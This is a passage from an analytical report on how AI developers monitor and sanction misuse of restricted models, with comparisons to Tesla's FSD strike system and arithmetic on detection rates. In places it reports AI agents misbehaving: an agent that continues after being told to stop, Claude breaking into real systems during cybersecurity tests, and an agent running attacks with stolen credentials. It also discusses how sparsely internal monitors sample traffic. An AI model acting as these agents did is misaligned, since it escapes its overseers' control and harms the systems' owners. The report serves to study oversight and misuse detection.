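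Developers also compare accounts, because an attacker may use more than one. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Checking any single exchange would have covered only part of the operation.

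The same records can reveal a model misbehaving on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user told it to stop. Its next action may look normal to anyone who has not seen the instruction.

### Where developers see less

The clearest gap in monitoring involves customers with no-retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep their content. Automated checks still run on their requests, but OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks evaluate each interaction separately. OpenAI must approve customers for these agreements, and it makes them responsible for their own users' compliance. It still keeps any customer's image for human review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in it.

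The two companies first tried different remedies. Anthropic required data to be stored, while OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could serve its most advanced models safely without retaining customers' data, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, uses automated software to look for patterns across interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type and severity of any problem.

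Anthropic soon adopted a similar design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* repeats the argument that effective detection requires storing data, but the new system stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention. It temporarily accepted the gap it had said was unsafe, though its instant checks still applied to those customers. The new system entered public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

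The table compares the main arrangements for business customers who use the models directly.

| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | Automated checks across requests | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard for Mythos and Fable | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, temporary no retention for Fable | Not stored | No | Nobody at Anthropic |
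| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account | Yes | Customer's own staff |
| OpenAI, no retention | Not stored | No | Nobody at OpenAI, except for suspected child abuse images |
| OpenAI, no retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Yes | Customer's own staff, with the same exception |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Yes | Nobody at OpenAI unless the law requires it, with the same exception |

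OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's no-retention terms for a model, after notifying the customer, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Cloud resellers leave another gap in monitoring. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, and the conversations that Anthropic requires them to keep stay with Amazon or Google. Pogorelec reports that under the new system those providers also operate the safeguards. Anthropic may lose little if the providers run the safeguards well, but no single company holds all the records, so comparing accounts across services depends on what the companies tell one another. Some checks may not apply on the cloud services at all. For example, Anthropic says it matches uploaded images against databases of known child abuse material on its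 "first-party services", meaning those it runs itself.

Contractors are harder still to watch. A contractor may use a customer's account from computers that the customer does not manage, and the developer sees only a request from a trusted company. The developer sees the same thing when a thief uses a stolen password. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Its new system checks for signs of such credentials.

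OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for others, and lets their administrators restrict it to particular employees and projects. These limits reduce the number of people to watch, but a developer still cannot tell from an approved account alone who is using it.

### Whether the most trusted customers are the least observed

The rules for the most restricted models do not exempt trusted customers from monitoring. Anthropic's temporary no-retention option covers Fable but not Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak program does not include no data retention, and customers who have that arrangement must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. But OpenAI's overview of the program mentions that requirement only for GPT-6 Cyber, not for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which seldom refuses attack work.

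The developers' employees see less of what some trusted customers are doing. OpenAI named banks including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi and Bank of America among its first Trusted Access participants. The security chiefs of those banks belong to a group that helped Anthropic design a system in which no Anthropic employee needs to read flagged content. FIS, a financial technology company that tests Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing, said the system would expand that work and send flags directly to FIS's security team.

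Independent researchers get less privacy than customers such as banks. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's no-retention option has never applied to personal ChatGPT plans, and Private Safety Processing does not cover them either. A researcher who joins Daybreak Blue on a personal plan gives OpenAI a government ID and remains under its ordinary monitoring, while a bank can keep its prompts private. The difference comes from the bank's legal duties and its value as a customer, so it is not evidence that the bank's staff are less likely to misuse the model.

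When the customer's team reviews the flags, the quality of monitoring depends on that team. It knows things the developer does not, such as which tests the company has authorised. It has good reason to catch a thief or a dishonest employee, but much less reason to report misconduct that the company ordered or would find embarrassing. Abdullahi reports that the team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, so Anthropic has little to check the team's account against.

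The developer also loses training data. Anthropic does not train its models or classifiers on data from the new system, although it may train them on flagged chats from ordinary consumers. Its detectors may therefore improve faster on consumer misuse than on the specialised work for which it restricted its most capable models.

The developer could close much of this gap by instead keeping everything and letting its staff read whatever the classifiers flagged. That would also reduce the privacy of people outside the program, because a bank's prompts may contain its clients' records and a law firm's may contain privileged advice. Customers told Anthropic that trusting another company with such data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts, and that some had rules on which individuals could see it.

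Storing prompts is especially risky for security teams, whose prompts may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anyone who broke into the stored data could use those descriptions to attack other systems. Classifiers are also more likely to flag security work because it looks like an attack, and Anthropic can keep flagged prompts for longer.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues that encryption and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a distant computer is running, could support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals and security incidents among the unsolved problems. Under Private Safety Processing, for instance, OpenAI can act against a customer based on a signal without seeing the conversation behind it. To prove that the work was legitimate, the customer may then have to hand over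 the content that the system was meant to keep private.

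## Warnings, strikes and expulsion, and how users respond

Tesla warned, suspended and expelled participants in FSD Beta, but it kept changing the rules, so drivers who behaved the same way could lose access for a few days or half a year.

### From a silent icon to a strike

Tesla's first sanction comes within seconds. On the 2020 Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot first showed a small icon of grey hands on a steering wheel, with a flashing blue light and no sound. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the hands turned red and the car gave a short tone. Two short tones came next, then a continuous one while the car slowed down and Autopilot shut off for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the sequence without penalty at any point before the shut-off. The software sometimes skipped steps, and in three cases went straight from the silent icon to the shut-off.

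In FSD Beta, a forced disengagement also counted as a strike. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta Strikeouts Now Last 2 Weeks* quotes release notes showing that strikes applied to the car, regardless of who was driving. Drivers could switch the software off themselves without incurring a strike, since taking over was their job.

In the program's first autumn of wider access, Tesla also sent warnings by email. *Tesla Punishing Inattentive FSD Beta Testers By Taking Beta Away* (Loveday, 2021) reprints one sent to owners whose cars had recorded at least two forced disengagements, or an audible alert for every 5 km driven. Tesla called the email their "only warning" and said the company would remove FSD Beta from the car if they ignored it.

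The 5 km threshold was lenient, equivalent to about 320 audible alerts per 1,000 miles. Beginners in Mueller and colleagues' study had about four per 1,000 miles in their first week. FSD Beta ran on city streets and may have produced more alerts than Autopilot, but a driver who reached the threshold must have been ignoring the silent icon almost all the time. Even so, Loveday found that the drivers seemed not to know what they had done wrong. The email did not include times or places that might have helped them work it out.

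### Resets and shorter suspensions

Tesla initially allowed three strikes. With version 10.8.1, it raised the limit to five and reset every tester's count to zero (Crider, 2022). Cars without a driver-facing camera kept the limit of three, according to Armstrong's *Tesla Is Resetting FSD Beta Strikes With Beta 10.69.25.2*, which dates the first mass reset to January 2022. The second came in August with version 10.69.1.

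A driver who reached the strike limit had to wait for the next reset, so the length of the suspension depended on the date of the last strike and on Tesla's release schedule. It could be a few days, or it could run from February to August. *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence*, from Not Tesla App, mentions users who said they had been out for more than six months. A penalty like this is hard to learn from, because its length has nothing to do with how badly the person drove. The resets also cleared the strikes of drivers who were one short of suspension.

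Around the end of 2022, Tesla replaced the open-ended wait with a suspension of "approximately two weeks". A few weeks later it began rolling out another mass reset. Armstrong could only guess why. Tesla had just opened the program to every North American buyer, and many of them had paid a great deal for a feature they could lose. Some users were complaining that the software had wrongly flagged them for using devices to defeat its monitoring.

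Tesla has since made the penalty lighter. By 2025 a suspension lasted seven days, and Tesla removed one strike for each week a driver went without a new one, according to Teslarati. In September 2025 Tesla shortened the required strike-free period to three and a half days (Tesla North, *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days*, 2025).

The current manual for the Netherlands, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, keeps those terms. Tesla suspends drivers from both FSD and the simpler Autosteer for one week after five forced disengagements, and it forgives one disengagement after three and a half days without another. Drivers can see on the touchscreen how many they have left. Tesla's *Autosteer*, from the manual for Mexico, has the same rule. Tesla's heaviest penalty is a permanent ban, which it can impose on drivers who use a device to defeat the attention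 checks.

Halving the forgiveness period made it much easier to avoid suspension. Under the seven-day rule, a driver who had a forced disengagement every four days would have no strikes lapse and would get a fifth strike 16 days after the first. Under the present rule, each strike lapses before the next one, so the same driver could have about 90 forced disengagements a year without ever being suspended.

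A suspension costs the driver little money. An owner in InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* complained in October 2025 that Tesla was still charging him $99 a month while he was locked out. At that price, a week's suspension costs about $23. For someone who relies on the software for a long commute, the inconvenience is probably a stronger deterrent than the money.

OpenAI took a much blunter approach in the DALL·E 2 preview, deactivating accounts after a confirmed breach. The difference makes some sense, because Tesla issues strikes automatically and a single one is weak evidence of misconduct. In eight of the nine forced disengagements for which Mueller and colleagues had usable video of the driver's hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the alerts began. A limit of five strikes allows for sensor errors. Most people also let their attention slip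 now and then and can correct it after a warning, whereas someone who asks for a forbidden image usually does so on purpose. But some of the people OpenAI removed had presumably misread the policy, and because it deactivated their accounts, it could not learn whether a warning would have been enough.

### What fourteen new drivers learned

Mueller and colleagues' 14 drivers had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road before their month with Autopilot. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention reminders. Of these, 98% ended at the silent stage. The rest, which the researchers call escalated alerts, went on to an audible tone or further, and 16 ended in a forced disengagement. The alert rates and durations below are the researchers' statistical estimates, which allow for differences between drivers.

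| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent alert, in seconds | 3.45 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Forced disengagements, all drivers | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64% (95% confidence interval 23% to 83%), while silent alerts became 26% more common. A silent alert carries no penalty, but a forced disengagement locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the alerts escalated.

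The drivers' reactions improved less than the shorter alerts suggest. Drivers with their hands off the wheel took 2.77 seconds to put one back on in the first week and 2.81 seconds in the fourth. They also let go again about a second sooner after the alert ended.

The researchers examined what drivers did from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Around silent alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, as did time looking at neither the road nor the car's screen. But glances at the screen fell by 8 points, so drivers may have been looking at the road almost as much as before. The study did not measure attention over whole trips, and in about a third of the silent alerts the cameras could not capture where the driver was looking.

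Only four people had a forced disengagement, and one of them had 12 of the 16. At least five of those 12 came in the first week, which would have been enough for suspension from FSD Beta under the 2022 rules. Three of the four people tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them two seconds after a shut-off. They may have missed or misunderstood the message on the screen, in which case the penalty could hardly have deterred them.

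Mueller and colleagues judge that forced disengagements are an effective deterrent, even for people prone to long lapses. That may be right, but the decline comes largely from one person, who was also getting used to a new car, and no comparison group drove without the penalty. The study also measured only alerts and forced disengagements, so it doesn't show whether the threat of a week's suspension deters drivers any further.

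### Satisfying the check

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 much more experienced users, who had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and FSD Beta for eight. Forty-six described becoming complacent with Autopilot. One claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up, and another was working on a laptop when the car entered a small town too fast and a police officer stopped it. Fifteen mentioned daydreaming or falling asleep.

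Some respondents had deliberately bypassed the hands-on-wheel check so that they could drive hands-free for long stretches. Nordhoff and colleagues class this as a knowing violation, unlike the mistakes of people who had misunderstood what Autopilot was for. More and louder alerts would not prevent it, because the bypassed check no longer detects that the driver's hands are off the wheel. Tesla therefore has good reason to punish it far more severely than a lapse of attention.

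Other drivers obeyed the rule without serving its purpose. One had nodded off with his hands on the wheel, and their weight was enough to register him as attentive. Several rested one hand on the wheel mainly to prevent warnings, and avoided using two because too much force would switch the system off. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that the sensor may therefore encourage one-handed driving, which goes against Tesla's instructions. One respondent said he would rather share the road with someone who was watching it with their hands off the wheel than with someone who had a hand on the wheel and was reading email.

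People learn to satisfy the rule that a developer enforces, which may differ from the safe behaviour the rule is meant to produce. Tesla wanted drivers to be ready to take over, but many learned only to apply the turning force that the steering wheel sensor required. Drivers can learn to satisfy a camera too. Warnings from an AI laboratory create the same problem, because they give malicious users a clue about which requests the classifier flags, as well as teaching careless users what to stop doing.

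The interviews also suggest that sanctions were not the main reason people paid attention. Respondents said they watched FSD Beta closely because it kept making mistakes. One had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Another said he gave FSD Beta "200% attention" and Autopilot about 80% of his normal attention. Nobody described becoming complacent with FSD Beta, and only two people mentioned driving hands-free with it, compared with 21 for Autopilot. Most respondents used both systems, so differences between the people cannot explain much of that gap.

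Tesla's penalty for FSD Beta was at its harshest when these interviews took place, between February and June 2022, and may have helped keep drivers alert. FSD Beta users were also driving in cities, which demand more attention than motorways. But if the software's mistakes kept drivers alert, better software will make them less alert, and Tesla would have to rely more on sanctions that it has been softening. These are also the drivers' own accounts, and people who liked the program may have been reluctant to admit to behaviour that could get them expelled.

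A suspension stops someone from misusing the software for a week, but they can still drive, so whether other people are safer depends on how that person drives without it. One respondent who read email and presentations while using Autopilot said he used to read the Wall Street Journal on his phone while driving a Honda Civic. Nineteen respondents said they had lost driving skills or felt uncomfortable in an ordinary car after getting used to Autopilot. A suspended driver might be more attentive without the software, or might be distracted and out of practice with nothing to keep the car in its lane. Neither the interviews nor the filming tracked anyone through a suspension.

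### Coming back after a ban

If an AI lab asks only for an email address, a person it expels may return the same day under another account, whereas a suspended Tesla driver has to wait a week. Anthropic's ban figures count accounts, and some people probably had several.

A ban can still be useful if it delays the user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this delay in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. The paper's hypothetical developer suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If they continue, the developer warns them, then bans their accounts, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also checks identities, so a banned user has trouble opening another account and attracts suspicion by trying.

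The developer measures the effect of bans in two tests. In the main one, a red team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, because with real bans they would spend most of their time locked out. It bases the penalty on the second test, in which a separate red team tries to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust that result to account for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

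These times feed into a model of risk:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause some large-scale harm, and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how much time such people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower p(t) by making the attempt take longer. If an attacker needs r answers and an unprotected model would let them use Q a day, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time lost to filters and bans. Some people give up before then. To find how much risk the model adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

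Clymer and colleagues do not measure how much a ban hinders an attacker, so the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that an attack takes 30 days of work with an unprotected model and 120 days with no model at all. Getting around the filters takes 10 days. The developer bans the attacker ten times, and the attacker returns each time. Everyone who persists long enough succeeds, but half of those still trying give up every 20 days.

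| Situation | Days needed | Successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 354 |
| Filters only | 40 | 250 |
| Filters and bans, with a tenth of a day to return | 41 | 241 |
| Filters and bans, with five days to return | 90 | 44 |
| No model | 120 | 16 |

Ten bans that each delay the attacker by a couple of hours prevent only 9 of the 250 attacks that get past the filters. If each return takes five days, the same bans prevent 206. At eight days per return, the attack would take 120 days, and the attacker would save no time by using the model. The number of accounts a developer bans is therefore a poor measure of protection unless one also knows how long it takes to get back in.

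Expulsion is harder to evade when a program checks identity at admission. Someone expelled from OpenAI's Daybreak program, for example, cannot register again with just a new email address, because the program also requires a government ID. They would need someone else's identity or access to an approved account. Besides costing an attacker time, a delay may give the developer time to block their method. The developer in the safety case updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered tricks, so an attacker's old method may no longer work after five days away.

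Strict identity checks prevent fewer successful attacks if attackers can switch to another company's model. Suppose that model has no bans and would let them finish in 45 days. They would use it instead of spending 90 days on the first developer's model, and 210 of the 1,000 attempts would succeed. The strict checks would then have reduced the number of successful attempts only from 241 to 210, although the first developer would record a large fall in misuse of its own model.

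Clymer and colleagues designed the model for lone beginners with less than $30,000, who need at least two weeks for an attempt. In a criminal group, one member can look for a way back in while the others keep working, so a ban may hardly slow the group down. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that such a safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The attacker in their illustration was active long enough to be banned ten times, but someone who needs only three answers may get them all before the first ban.

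## How much misuse is caught and how much is missed

In May 2022, OpenAI published figures on flagged images from its DALL·E 2 preview. Jang reported that participants had created over 3 million images. Software had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags as breaches.

Jang did not say how many images people downloaded or shared. Even if they had downloaded or shared all 3 million, the software would have flagged about 1,500, and reviewers would have confirmed about 450 of those as breaches. The real numbers were probably lower, since people tend to discard most images they generate.

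Precision was therefore about 30%. If OpenAI had deactivated accounts on flags alone, about seven in ten flags would have led it to deactivate an account over an image that broke no rule. Still, fewer than one in 2,800 of the images downloaded or shared were wrongly flagged.

These figures are not enough to compute recall, because they don't include the breaches the software missed. If reviewers did confirm 450 breaches and the software missed another 50, its recall was 90%. If it missed 4,050, its recall was 10%, but breaches would still have made up only 0.15% of all images, few enough for a casual observer to overlook. A low flag rate could therefore mean that participants rarely broke the rules or that the software missed most of the breaches.

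### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose a service has one million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of innocent users. It flags 90 of the malicious users and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged users are malicious, so precision is 0.9%, even though the classifier classifies 99% of users correctly.

In general, if b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of innocent users flagged:

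Precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by r/f, which is 90 here. Those odds start at about 1 to 10,000, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 111.

The next table shows what happens to the same classifier if the developer gets better at keeping malicious people out.

| Malicious users per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Missed |
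|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |

When screening admits fewer malicious users, a larger share of the classifier's flags fall on innocent people. The program is still safer, because the classifier misses one malicious user instead of ten. But reviewers now see about 1,100 innocent people for every malicious one and may stop looking closely.

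Early-access programs avoid much of this problem because they are small. With 2,000 participants and the same classifier, reviewers would have about 20 false alarms to read. A program for security researchers would have more false alarms, because their honest work looks like an attack.

Improving the classifier enough to fix the problem is hard. If 100 of a million users were malicious, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.009%, without catching fewer malicious users, for even half of the flags to be correct. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms but misses more real breaches.

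A second check helps more. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 81 of the 90 true flags and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision would rise to 45%, but the developer would miss nine more malicious users. If people did the second check, at ten minutes per flagged user, it would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one person.

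### Checking what nobody flagged

A developer can estimate what its software misses by picking unflagged uses at random and having people check them. If a share p of unflagged uses are breaches, the chance that n random samples contain none is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01% and n = 30,000, that chance is just under 5%. So if reviewers check 30,000 samples and find them all clean, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of unflagged uses are breaches. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean samples.)

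Such an audit would have been very informative for the DALL·E 2 preview. Suppose OpenAI had confirmed 450 breaches among the 3 million images, then checked 30,000 unflagged images and found them all clean. It could have concluded that at most 0.01% of the images, or 300, were missed breaches, and so that recall was at least 60%. At ten seconds an image, the check would have taken about 83 hours.

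The method is much weaker against misuse that is rare and severe. In the example with 100 malicious users, ten remain among the 989,911 people whom the classifier did not flag. The developer would have to investigate about 256,000 of those people, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one malicious user. On a service with a billion uses, a limit of 0.01% still allows up to 100,000 breaches. Reviewers also have to recognise a breach, which is difficult when each step of an attack looks harmless.

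Developers also run some automated checks on only a sample of traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates at which Anthropic monitors its own internal traffic, and for one category the rate is 0.2%. If the monitor picks exchanges independently, it has an 86% chance of checking at least one exchange in a run of 1,000. Sampling at that rate could reveal a long campaign but would almost certainly miss a single dangerous answer. This monitor is meant to catch misbehaving models, but the arithmetic would be the same for users.

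An audit also covers only the records someone thought to search. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. It found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, it noticed that the search had left out a set with internet access, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and no others as serious. A search for abusive users could leave out records in the same way.

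Developers can also estimate recall with less work. Testers can pose as abusers while the developer counts how many of their attempts the software flags, although this covers only the kinds of misuse that testers think of. Reports from outside the company can help cover other kinds. If victims, police and other companies report 50 abusive accounts and the software had already flagged 40 of them, its recall is about 80%. That estimate is too high if outsiders tend to report the same conspicuous accounts that the software flags.

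### Misuse that OpenAI did not predict

Testers and policy writers can miss a great deal. OpenAI found that people misused GPT-3 in ways that neither its staff nor outside researchers had predicted. It stopped "hundreds" of actors, but nobody can turn that number into a rate because OpenAI did not publish the number of users or an estimate of undetected misuse.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to use the model to write long misleading texts, as people had done by hand in earlier influence operations. That forecast was mistaken, and the cap had little effect on policy violations.

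OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Such gaps make recall hard to measure, because reviewers can count a use as a breach only if a rule forbids it. A detector could catch nearly every breach of the written policy and still miss much of the harm.

OpenAI learned some things from real use that standard tests could not have shown. Academic datasets often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing, and some kinds of output, such as erotic content, turned out to be correlated with misuse. A developer can monitor such output as a sign of misuse even when the output itself is not the concern. OpenAI ended its account by asking what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

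### The laboratories' threat reports

By 2025, Anthropic was regularly publishing accounts of misuse it had stopped. That August, Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective" and acknowledged that criminals kept looking for ways around them. Its cases included a shop for stolen payment cards and a bot for romance scams. A list of cases a developer caught cannot show that its safeguards are effective, because it leaves out the cases the developer missed.

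Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and its investigators had found these accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that 67.3% of them were used to write malware with AI, and 6.5% were used to get AI's help in moving through networks that the users had already broken into.

The gap may partly reflect what is easy to detect. A request for malware is often recognisable by itself, whereas commands for moving through a network can resemble ordinary administration. If Anthropic caught half of the malware writers and a tenth of the people moving through networks, a ratio of ten to one among those caught would mean a real ratio of about two to one. Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid its monitoring.

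Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

Two cases suggest that a developer can catch an attacker too late to prevent harm. One operator, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but that did not recover the records. In the other case, attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations using a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model.

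Recall does not measure this delay, because an attacker counts as caught whether the flag comes on the first day or the last. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A system that flagged that attack the next morning would have perfect recall for it but would have prevented little of it.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse of any kind that it reported on them was one case of illicit distillation, which is training another model on a model's outputs without permission. This is mildly encouraging about the models' safeguards and vetting. But Mythos had few users, and Fable had been available for less than three months by the end of August, with an interruption in June. Criminals had much more time to misuse the older models.

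Some of Anthropic's leads come from intelligence partners and public sources, which its *Threat Intelligence* page lists alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff. If Anthropic published how many abusive accounts outsiders reported to it, and how many of those its software had already flagged, readers could roughly estimate what share of abusive accounts the software catches.

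### Eleven months without a record

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons were off for about 50,000 contractors. The contractors worked for outside vendors and gave feedback on Anthropic's models, most of them in open-ended conversations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses the gap, which covered all of their traffic, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) attributes it to a setting intended only for internal use, which had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. The logs would therefore have contained no flags for these contractors, whether or not any of them had sought help with biological weapons.

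Anthropic had left it to the vendors to vet these contractors. It now thinks someone with hostile intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that the contractors and other people on the platforms had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

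Staff read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so this reassuring conclusion depends on what share of harmful exchanges the model caught. A random check of unflagged exchanges would not have settled the matter either, because even if 30,000 sampled exchanges had all been harmless, up to 13,300 of the 133 million could still have been harmful.

Anthropic's case therefore rests partly on its argument that serious help with building a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks, since most of these conversations were short. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this because someone who is stuck on one step may need only one good answer, which a short conversation could provide. Monitoring participants for patterns over weeks works well if Anthropic is right, but if thezvi is right, the developer has to catch the single exchange.

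Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it did not know about. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 for the organisations it had chosen for Project Glasswing. A small group of outsiders began using the model the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). They belonged to a private chat channel about unreleased AI models, and someone working for an Anthropic contractor reportedly helped them get in. They gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, and were still using the model when the story ran on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems and had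 no evidence that the access had spread further or affected its own core systems.

The outsiders reportedly used the model to build simple websites. They had access when the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reportedly did not, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*.

The outsiders' requests for simple websites were a breach because Anthropic had not approved the people making them. A classifier looking for attacks, however accurate, would have had no reason to flag the requests. To catch the breach, Anthropic would have had to check whether it had approved each user. The outsiders apparently meant no harm, but that was luck, and a criminal group with the same access could have looked for flaws to exploit.

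Anthropic later described what is probably the same incident. Someone outside the company tipped it off in April, The Next Web reports. Anthropic found that a handful of contractors at companies that label its data had obtained an API key through a security flaw. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The month, the length of exposure and the route through a vendor match Bloomberg's report, although Bloomberg described a chat group rather than contractors.

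The model was exposed for two weeks, and Anthropic was unaware of this for more than 99% of that time and spent the rest responding. According to thezvi, Anthropic later reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Thezvi agreed that use for biological weapons was unlikely and worried more that someone had used the access for distillation.

In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access through the approved organisations, and each addition to the group made a leak more likely. Even if each of 5,000 people had only a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have obtained the model. The incident does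 not establish that, but it suggests that getting in did not require a government's resources.

### What OpenAI did after a correct flag

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, a human reviewer confirmed a breach of OpenAI's rules, and the company banned the user. In February 2026, that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight victims died, including five pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

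ChatGPT is a general service, not an early-access program, but OpenAI used the same sequence of flag, review and ban that it had used for DALL·E 2. By the usual measures, the June decision was a success, because the flag was correct and OpenAI acted on it within its own service.

OpenAI did not tell the police. Its vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had considered a referral but had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral. Fortune (2026) reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

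Before O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered under the new criteria. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

A lower threshold for referring users to the police also produces more false alarms, which can send the police to an innocent person's home. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and very few of those who write about violence go on to commit it, so the base-rate problem applies to referrals as well as bans. Human review reduces the number of false alarms, but reviewers see only the conversation, while the police may know about a person's history or access to weapons. That is a reason to refer some cases in which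 the developer is unsure.

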